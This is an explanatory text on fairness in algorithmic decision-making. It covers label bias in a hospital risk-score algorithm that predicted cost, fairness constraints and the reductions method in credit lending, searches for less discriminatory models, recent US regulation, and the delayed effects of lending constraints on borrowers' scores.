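High-risk care management programs give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and additional primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide whom to offer them to. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, primary care doctors received information about the patient and were asked to consider enrolling them.

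The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the health system treated this prediction as a measure of need.

Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores and prediction target of the one they studied, along with the patients' later health records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the results.

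### Equal scores, unequal sickness

The researchers tested calibration twice, once against costs and once against health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm passes the first test, since Black and white patients with equal scores went on to have roughly equal costs. It fails the second, because Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients at that threshold. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. The difference in blood sugar control alone was large enough to imply a 30% difference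 in mortality.

The two tests give different results because Black patients had lower health costs than equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, and the difference was $1,144 among people with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that trust and doctors' attitudes probably matter too. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

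Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this. Suppose a health system spends $5,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $4,000 on Black patients, and an algorithm predicts everyone's spending perfectly. If the cut-off is $20,000, white patients qualify with four conditions and Black patients with five. The algorithm makes no mistakes about cost, so it satisfies both calibration and equalized odds when judged against cost. (Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems.) But suppose the program is meant for anyone with at least four conditions, and 40% of the Black patients in that group have exactly four. The algorithm excludes them, so its true positive rate judged against need is 60% for Black patients and 100% for white patients.

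More generally, suppose the recorded target Y equals need N multiplied by a factor k that depends on the group G. If a score R is calibrated to the target, so that E[Y | R, G] = R, then

E[N | R, G] = R / k

The group with the smaller k has greater need at every score. A fairness constraint computed from Y cannot detect this difference because k drops out of the comparison.

A reward in reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way. For example, a policy might assign nurse visits each month and be rewarded for the spending that the visits prevent. If preventing a crisis saves $5,000 on a white patient and $4,000 on an equally ill Black patient, the policy will learn to send nurses to white patients first. Its estimates of savings may be equally accurate for both groups, so checking their accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Exploration wouldn't help either, because it would only produce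 more data about savings.

### Correcting the target

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a program without the gap in health. They replaced white patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

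The rise to 46.5% is the study's best-known result, but a hospital would not get it by changing the target. The simulation compared patients by how many conditions they actually had and deliberately replaced white patients with Black ones, whereas a real algorithm has to predict who will be ill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly attributes the rise to relabelling.

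To test the effect of relabelling, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different target and none using race as an input. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
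|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for less of the total spending, but more of the illness and nearly as much of the avoidable cost. Whether this counts as a trade-off depends on what the program is for. The change makes the algorithm less accurate for an insurer that only wants to predict next year's bills, but more accurate for a hospital that wants to find sick people.

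Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The enrolled patients also accounted for no more of the hospital's total chronic illness than the randomly chosen ones did. Administrative rules limited who could enrol, so the comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' judgment, but it gives little support to the idea that human review will fix a biased score.

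### How to test a target

Hospital records do not measure need directly, but an evaluator can compare groups at the same risk score using several imperfect measures, preferably ones with different weaknesses. Costs depend on access to treatment, diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, and laboratory values depend on whether anyone ordered the test. If the measures give different results, as cost and illness do here, the evaluator has to decide which is closest to the program's purpose.

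It also helps to judge an algorithm by an outcome other than its training target. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to study how the choice of inputs affects enrolment when the target is cost. It evaluates the models by whether patients have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Adding an input that affects spending but not illness can improve predictions of cost while making the algorithm worse at finding sick people.

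Health records also have racial biases. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes, so a model that predicts diagnosed diabetes will underestimate their risk. Results from a blood test given to everyone would be a better target, but hospitals rarely have them.

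This objection probably strengthens the original finding. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go unrecorded, the true gap in health at equal scores is larger than 26.3%. The objection is more of a problem for the remedy, because an algorithm trained on recorded conditions will still miss some sick Black patients.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) extends the objection to data that represent medical practice well and contain only correct diagnoses. Even with such data, a decision maker wants to know the diagnosis a patient *would have received* if practice were equally reliable for everyone. No one can observe that diagnosis, so although comparing several measures can reveal a bad target, it cannot confirm that a target is good.

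The sickest patients may not benefit most from the program. A nurse may do little for someone in the last stage of an illness, but a great deal for someone with moderate diabetes who keeps missing appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that those with the greatest need benefit most. Estimating benefit properly would require comparing similar patients with and without the program, ideally by assigning places at random. Avoidable costs may be a better proxy for benefit than the number of conditions, since these programs work mainly by preventing crises, but they are still costs and could have some of the same bias.

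### What the manufacturer did

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the inputs and the training process unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

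This is good evidence that the target caused most of the bias, though it comes from a test on data, not from a program treating patients. In 2019 the manufacturer and the researchers were still planning to add the improvements to a future version. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that predicting cost was reasonable, since one aim of the program was to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

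### Rules about targets and race

US rules address the use of race as an input more directly than the choice of prediction target. A 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, this includes tools that determine eligibility for care. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic. The care management algorithm used age and sex, so this search should find it, but a hospital that searched only for tools that use race would miss it.

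The American College of Radiology warned that reorganisation and changing priorities at the US health department, HHS, had made future enforcement uncertain. In June 2026, after a court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination. But in July it ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programs. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

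*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule. That is doubtful for 2019, because the Title VI regulations then prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains. The statement would be safer now that HHS has removed those provisions. An enforcement policy that looks for intent is poorly suited to cases like this, because a badly chosen target can unintentionally produce a large disparity. But the change applies only to Title VI, and other statutes still recognise disparate impact.

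KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools. The standard estimate of kidney function, for example, used to include an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of otherwise similar white patients. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* notes that this could restrict Black patients' access to transplants.

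Whether removing race improves an algorithm depends on what the algorithm predicts. If it predicts cost, giving it race would let it learn that Black patients' care costs less and lower their scores further. If it predicts the right thing, race may make the predictions more accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues make this point in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the playbook and adds that anyone who wants to omit race should explain why the social benefit outweighs the harm from less accurate care. Runquist's guide for hospital leaders, *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026), offers criteria for deciding when to keep race in a model.

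Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients with equal scores only because the hospital had recorded each patient's race, even though the algorithm never used it. Medicare's administrators stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that dropping this information from mortality calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres look better or worse with no change in their care.

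## Lending by credit score under different fairness constraints

Changing the target helped the hospital because cost was a poor measure of need. A lender that predicts repayment has a better target, but among people who would repay, its approval rates may still differ between groups. The lender can keep the target and constrain its decisions. Hardt and colleagues used US credit scores to calculate how much several such constraints would cost a lender.

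### Five lending policies

The data come from a Federal Reserve report to Congress and cover 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. People count as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The protected characteristic is race, categorized as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white.

US lenders commonly require a credit score of 620 for prime loans, a score at which 82% of people do not default. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even at that rate, meaning that a bad loan loses $82 for every $18 that a good one earns. They found the most profitable thresholds for this lender under each of five rules.

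| Policy | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | for each group, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| One threshold for all | the score at which 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | by group, approving the same share of repayers | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | by group and partly at random, approving the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters | 80.2% |
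| Statistical parity | by group, approving the same share of applicants | 69.8% |

The single-threshold policy uses a score of 620 for everyone, while the other policies use a different threshold for each group. Within each group, the equal opportunity and average equalized odds thresholds lie between the most profitable threshold and the one that gives parity. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) shows that, in credit score data of this kind, Black people who repay tend to have lower scores than white people who repay. A lender therefore needs a lower threshold for Black applicants to approve the same share of people who repay in both groups.

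Using one threshold for everyone yields almost the maximum profit, partly because small groups hardly affect the total. The data in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* include 133,165 white people and 18,274 Black people. But under both the single-threshold and maximum-profit policies, Black people who would repay are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian people who would. Statistical parity reverses this disadvantage, while equal opportunity removes it and reduces profit by less than a quarter as much.

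The ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages. A borrower with a score of 620 has an 18% chance of defaulting on some account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. The calculation also leaves out how a loan changes the borrower's later score, which the next section covers.

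*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* tested equal predictive values, which Hardt and colleagues did not, using credit scores of white and Black people. The most accurate policy was right 88.2% of the time, and 91% of the white borrowers and 79% of the Black borrowers it approved repaid. Equalising this repayment rate at 91%, along with the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. No threshold on the score can produce the required decisions for white applicants, so the lender would need a more complicated rule.

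### Why equalized odds can require a coin flip

Each threshold gives a group a true positive rate (the share of repayers approved) and a false positive rate (the share of defaulters approved). Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the pairs for all possible thresholds form the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, and the lender can normally find thresholds that achieve this. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, so the groups must be at a point their ROC curves share, and the curves may not meet at any useful point.

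Suppose a threshold for group B approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. The score predicts better in group A, where the threshold that approves 30% of defaulters approves 80% of repayers, so no single threshold there matches group B's rates. A strict threshold in group A approves 50% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, and a lenient one approves 90% and 50%. If the lender chooses between these two by a fair coin flip for each applicant, it approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters on average, as in group B. Applicants above the strict threshold always get a loan, those below the lenient one never do, and those in between get one half the time.

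In the credit data, the score was most accurate for white people, but equalized odds forced the lender to predict as badly for every group as for the one that was hardest to predict. This is why it cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. It also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would repay found it slightly harder to get a loan than under equal opportunity. These drawbacks seem large relative to the benefit of equal treatment for people who will default.

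### The objection to thresholds by race

Every policy in the table except the single threshold uses the applicant's race openly, even the one that only maximises profit. This raises the problem of disparate treatment described in the first section. Defenders of these policies can answer that a score may mean different things in different groups, or that it may understate the merits of people in one group. Whether either is true depends on what the score measures.

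Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show that statistics may not be enough to determine whether a score is fair. In the first, the score depends partly on a feature such as the language spoken at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the second, the score depends only on wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Only the first looks like racial profiling, yet the score, the group and the outcome have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any criterion computed from these three gives the same result for both.

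In both cases, the same correction achieves equalized odds by shifting each group's score by a fixed amount. In the first case this removes the effect of a proxy for race, but in the second it makes the lender treat equally wealthy people differently because of their race, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a form of "corrective discrimination". They therefore recommend using their criteria to find possible problems and do not treat a violation as proof of unfairness.

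### Before, during or after training

A lender can set a different score threshold for each group after training, without changing the model. This takes little work and requires only summary statistics on scores, groups and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the best possible prediction from all the available data, including race, adjusting it afterwards gives the best possible policy under equalized odds or equal opportunity. If the score is nearly optimal, so is the adjusted policy. But the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

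A designer can also change the data before training. One method weights the training examples so that group and outcome are no longer correlated, as Amsterdam did in a case covered later. Another relabels some examples near the boundary between approval and refusal. Any learning algorithm can then use the new data, but the resulting model may not satisfy the constraint.

The remaining option is to build the constraint into training. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) criticize earlier methods of this kind for working only with particular types of model and often enforcing a weaker condition than the designer wanted. Their reductions approach works with any learning algorithm that can give some mistakes more weight than others. It needs the protected characteristic during training but not when the lender decides on an application.

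### The reductions method

Suppose the lender wants approximate statistical parity. In the notation of the first section, where D = 1 denotes approval and G the group, the constraint for each group g is

|Pr(D = 1 | G = g) − Pr(D = 1)| ≤ ε

Each group's approval rate may differ from the overall rate by at most ε. As *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out, two groups' rates can therefore differ by up to 2ε. For equalized odds, the same condition would apply separately among repayers and among defaulters.

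The learner may use a random mixture Q of models, as in the coin flip above. It looks for the mixture with the smallest error rate, err(Q), among those that satisfy every constraint. Each absolute value gives two constraints, one against approving too many people in the group and one against approving too few. Let v_k(Q) be the signed gap in constraint k, so that the constraint is v_k(Q) ≤ ε. The Lagrangian combines the error and the constraints in one formula:

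L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k (v_k(Q) − ε)

Each multiplier λ_k is zero or more and sets the penalty for exceeding the limit in constraint k. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a learner chooses Q to minimize L and an opponent chooses the multipliers to maximize it. If Q breaks a constraint, the opponent can make L arbitrarily large by raising that constraint's multiplier. If Q satisfies them all, the opponent can do no better than set every multiplier to zero, which leaves only the error. The learner's best choice is therefore the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints. To make the calculation manageable, the method limits the sum of the multipliers to some number B.

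The algorithm plays this game repeatedly:

1. It starts with a running total θ_k = 0 for each constraint and sets the prices to λ_k = B exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)).
2. It trains the model that minimises L at these prices.
3. It measures the model's gaps and adds η(v_k − ε) to each θ_k, where η is a small step size. Constraints that the model violates become more expensive, and the others become cheaper.
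4. It repeats this until neither side could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average play so far.

The result is an equal mixture of all the models trained along the way. For each applicant, the lender draws one of them at random and follows its decision.

Step 2 is the "reduction" that gives the method its name, because at fixed prices the fairness problem becomes an ordinary weighted classification problem. Suppose group A makes up 80% of n applicants and group B 20%. The model approves too few people in group B, and the price of that violation is 0.1. The Lagrangian then includes the term

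0.1 × [Pr(D = 1) − Pr(D = 1 | G = B)]

One more approval raises the overall rate by 1/n, which costs 0.1/n. If the applicant belongs to group B, it also raises that group's rate by 1/(0.2n), which saves 0.5/n. An ordinary mistake costs 1/n. Measured in mistakes, approving someone therefore costs an extra 0.1 in group A and saves 0.4 in group B. This changes the weight of each kind of mistake:

| | Refusing someone who would repay | Approving someone who would default |
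|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 1 |
| Group A | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Group B | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A standard learning algorithm can train on examples with these weights without any information about fairness. If the model may use the applicant's group, the weights have the same effect as setting a separate approval threshold for each group. They move the threshold from a repayment probability of 50%, where it would be without a constraint, to 55% in group A and 30% in group B.

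A model that may not use group membership has to rely on features that are more common in group B. Two applicants with identical records then get the same chance of a loan, which answers part of the objection to separate thresholds by race. But the model may reward a feature mainly because it indicates race, so the method can replace open use of race with use of its proxies.

### What the method guarantees

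Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture's error rate on new applicants exceeds the lowest achievable under the constraint by at most 2ν plus a sampling error. The mixture's gaps exceed their limits by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus a sampling error. For most types of model, the sampling error in a group's gap shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from that group, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has a sampling error ten times as large.

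The worst-case bound on running time is very loose. With two groups, B = 100 and ν = 0.05, the optimisation adds at most 1.1 percentage points to the gap and 10 points to the error rate, but the bound allows about 100 million rounds of training to reach that accuracy. The theorem also assumes that each round finds the best model for the weighted problem, which common learning algorithms do only approximately. It covers only applicants drawn from the same population as the training data.

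Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method on four datasets, covering US incomes, COMPAS, the US bar exam and occupations in the Dutch census. They trained on three quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch data. The reductions method matched or outperformed the alternatives. Reweighting the data often left a substantial disparity. Adjusting decisions after training removed the disparity but sometimes produced more errors than the reductions method.

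The method requires each constraint to compare groups whose membership does not depend on the model's decisions, such as all repayers in group B. This excludes calibration and equal predictive values, because the model determines who gets a loan. The guarantee is also not useful if a designer imposes criteria that contradict each other. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

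A lender that objects to random mixtures of models can try a grid of fixed penalties for violating the fairness constraint and choose a single model. On the test data, this did almost as well as the mixtures. The search for statistical parity has one dimension with two groups. With four groups it has three dimensions, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too much computation.

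### Groups within groups

A policy can satisfy parity for each protected characteristic and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of them. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves 30 white men, 70 white women, 70 Black men and 30 Black women. Its approval rate is 50% for each race and 50% for each sex. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find no disparity, although Black women get loans at less than half the rate of Black men.

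The obvious remedy is to add a constraint for every combination of protected attributes. The reductions method allows this even when groups overlap, so a designer can set constraints for women, Black people and Black women at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the income data with four groups, defined by sex and by whether a person was white, and it still matched or outperformed the alternatives.

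As more characteristics are added, the amount of data becomes a limit before computing power does. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 separate groups. The bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from two groups to 1,024 makes the bound less than five times as large. But 50,000 applicants divided equally would leave about 49 in each group, and an approval rate near 50% would then have a typical sampling error of about seven percentage points. Real groups are unequal in size, so many would be even smaller.

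*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) avoids listing every group by replacing the group penalties with an auditor, a second learning algorithm that looks for the subgroup with the worst violation. Someone still has to decide which characteristics may define a subgroup. The method gives less weight to violations in smaller subgroups, which limits the sampling problem but gives very small groups little protection. Finding the worst subgroup can also be as hard as the most difficult learning problems, so in practice the auditor uses methods that may miss it.

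### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

A lender can also reduce disparities without a formal constraint by training many models and choosing an equally accurate one with a smaller gap in approval rates. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. In a US disparate impact case, an applicant first shows that a lending policy produces a gap, and the lender then argues that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by presenting an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller gap.

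Many such models can exist because accuracy limits the number of mistakes but not which applicants they affect. Two models that each misclassify 1,500 of 10,000 applicants may misclassify different people, so a group's approval rate may differ between the models. Arbitrary choices in training, such as which records to sample and in what order to process them, can also lead to different models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that different kinds of model, such as a linear model and a random forest (which combines many decision trees), can be equally accurate but use the data in different ways.

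Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when equal approval rates must reduce accuracy. The lender in the first section had 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. Its usefulness is measured here as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A lender with perfect foresight could give both groups a 50% approval rate by approving all 70 repayers and 30 defaulters from group B. Its usefulness would be 1 − 30/130 = 0.77. The actual lender's is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so some set of decisions is more useful than the actual lender's and has no gap in approval rates.

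This weakens the claim that a gap is unavoidable, but it does not give the lender a model. The better decisions depend on knowing who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic model may not achieve them. They also proved that finding the least discriminatory decisions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. However, an algorithm with full information about the population can get arbitrarily close, so a lender cannot easily excuse a large avoidable gap by saying that the best model is hard to find.

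### Whether the smaller gap lasts

A model that looks fairer on old data may not be fairer to new applicants. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that approves only the people who repaid in the lender's development data, plus everyone who applied after the model went into use. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap between groups on the second, but no lender could use it. Testing it on data that played no part in training or choosing the model would reveal the problem, but a court usually has no such data. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if it can reasonably be expected to be as accurate and have a significantly smaller gap in future.

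They tested a simple search on public data. The search chose whichever of 100 retrained models had the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and they then measured that model on separate test data. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 models at predicting whether US adults earn more than $50,000.

| Model and method of retraining | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on test data |
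|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

The random forests became slightly fairer and slightly more useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not significantly reduce it. The search found the model with the smallest gap on test data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as picking one of the 100 at random. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing firms for this.

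Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, addressed the question of when a lender may stop. If the smallest gap after t models is u, then the expected reduction from training one more is at most

u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

with probability at least 1 − δ, under an assumption about how much test results flatter the chosen model. The expression in brackets limits the chance that the next model will be better, and the improvement cannot exceed u itself. With a gap of ten percentage points and δ = 5%, the limit is 1.1 points after 61 models and 0.1 after 1,001. A lender can stop when the limit falls below what it considers worth the cost of another model, and show the calculation to a court.

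In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the gaps between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The spread in gaps is much larger than the gains in the table because it is the difference between the extremes of 5,000 models, whereas Laufer and colleagues compared a chosen model with the average. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average.

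Hays and colleagues sampled only 3,000 records at a time, while lenders may have millions. The researchers expect models trained on more data to vary less, so retraining would help less. The certificate also covers only repetitions of the same training procedure, so a lender could pass the test with a poor procedure and never learn that better data or different features would have reduced the gap much further. Retraining can be combined with formal constraints. When the researchers used Fairlearn, a software package that includes the reductions method, the gaps were smaller overall but still varied considerably from model to model.

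### US lending rules in 2026

Legal pressure on lenders to search for such models has weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had encouraged the search. On April 22, 2026, it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and stated that the act does not recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed, effective July 21.

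The rule may not survive in court. It is unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's reading of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule. The rule interprets only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Laufer and colleagues list the Fair Housing Act as a separate basis for disparate impact claims.

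Disparate treatment is still banned, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes, and lenders must still tell refused applicants the principal reasons. Setting different thresholds by race is therefore legally risky, even when it would help a disadvantaged group. Randomised decisions would also be awkward to explain, because the true reason for some refusals would be a random draw. The CFPB has also forbidden lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to people who might otherwise not get it.

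States can still impose their own rules. New Jersey has adopted one on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The objection has some force even when a lender searches among models that never use race, because the lender chooses a model partly by its effect on racial groups. But the lender then applies the same model to every applicant, which is considerably different from giving two people with the same score different answers because of their race.

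## A simulated lender whose decisions change its borrowers

The previous section compared lending policies on a fixed set of credit scores, but lending changes those scores. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score, and a default lowers it, usually by more. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) modeled this effect and found that a constraint meant to help a disadvantaged group can lower that group's scores. Later researchers simulated many rounds of lending and used reinforcement learning to look for policies that stay fair as the borrowers change.

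### How lending changes a group's average score

In their simulation on credit data, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and that defaulting takes away 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. Applicants whom the lender refuses keep their scores. The change in a group's mean score is

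Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves, and Δ(x) is their expected change.

Suppose, as in the first section, that a lender earns 1 on a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one, so that it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. The disadvantaged group B has 100 members:

| People in group B | Chance of repaying | Expected score change from a loan | Lender's expected profit per loan |
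|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 30 | 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 30 | 30% | −82.5 | −2.5 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves only the 20 safest people, and the group's mean score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points. If the lender approves more people, safest first, the mean change rises to 12 points at a selection rate of 40%, then falls to 10.5 points at 44% and zero at about 71%. Above that, it is negative. Liu and colleagues call the graph of mean change against selection rate the outcome curve.

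Now suppose group A has 900 members, of whom 80% repay with probability 90% and the rest with probability 50%. The unconstrained lender approves 80% of group A. Under statistical parity, it must approve the same share of both groups. Between 20% and 80%, each extra percentage point adds nine profitable loans in group A, which together earn 4.5, and one loan in group B, which loses at most 2.5. The lender therefore approves 80% of both groups. Group B gets four times as many loans as before, and its mean score falls by 7.5 points.

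The result depends on how large group A is, because its profits pay for the losses in group B.

| Members of group A | Selection rate under parity | Mean score change in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 400 | 70% | +0.75 |
| 900 | 80% | −7.5 |

When group A has 200 members, parity gives group B its best possible result, but the lender halves its lending to group A. Parity is most likely to harm small minorities, which are often the groups it is meant to protect.

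### When a constraint helps or harms

A lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's mean score if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary loans, since a lender can lose the whole amount but earns only the interest. In the example, a loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to be profitable but only a 67% chance to raise the borrower's expected score.

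Statistical parity never gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than an unconstrained lender would. In the example, the group's mean score rises more than it would without the constraint if the approval rate shared by both groups is between 20% and 44%. Between 44% and 71% the score still rises, but by less than it would without the constraint. At 71% it does not change, and above that it falls.

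Equal opportunity can also have any of these effects, but the lender often lends less under it than under parity. With 900 people in group A, equal opportunity would lead the lender to approve 70% of group B and about 76% of group A, and group B's mean score would rise by 0.75 points. The lender stops there because finding more repayers in group B would mean lending to people of whom only 30% repay.

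Equal opportunity can also harm a group by making the lender lend too little to it. Suppose group B consists of a few very safe borrowers and many who would almost certainly default. An unconstrained lender approves nearly all the repayers in group B, so its true positive rate may already be higher than group A's, even though its selection rate is lower. Equalising the true positive rates would then mean fewer loans for group B. Liu and colleagues found cases where parity harms the disadvantaged group and equal opportunity helps it, and cases where the reverse is true, so neither is safer in general.

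They then used the same credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, for white and Black people only. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending had similar results and did not lower it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it. Without a constraint, such a bank lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it refuses many whose scores a loan would raise. A constraint can lead it to lend to some of them.

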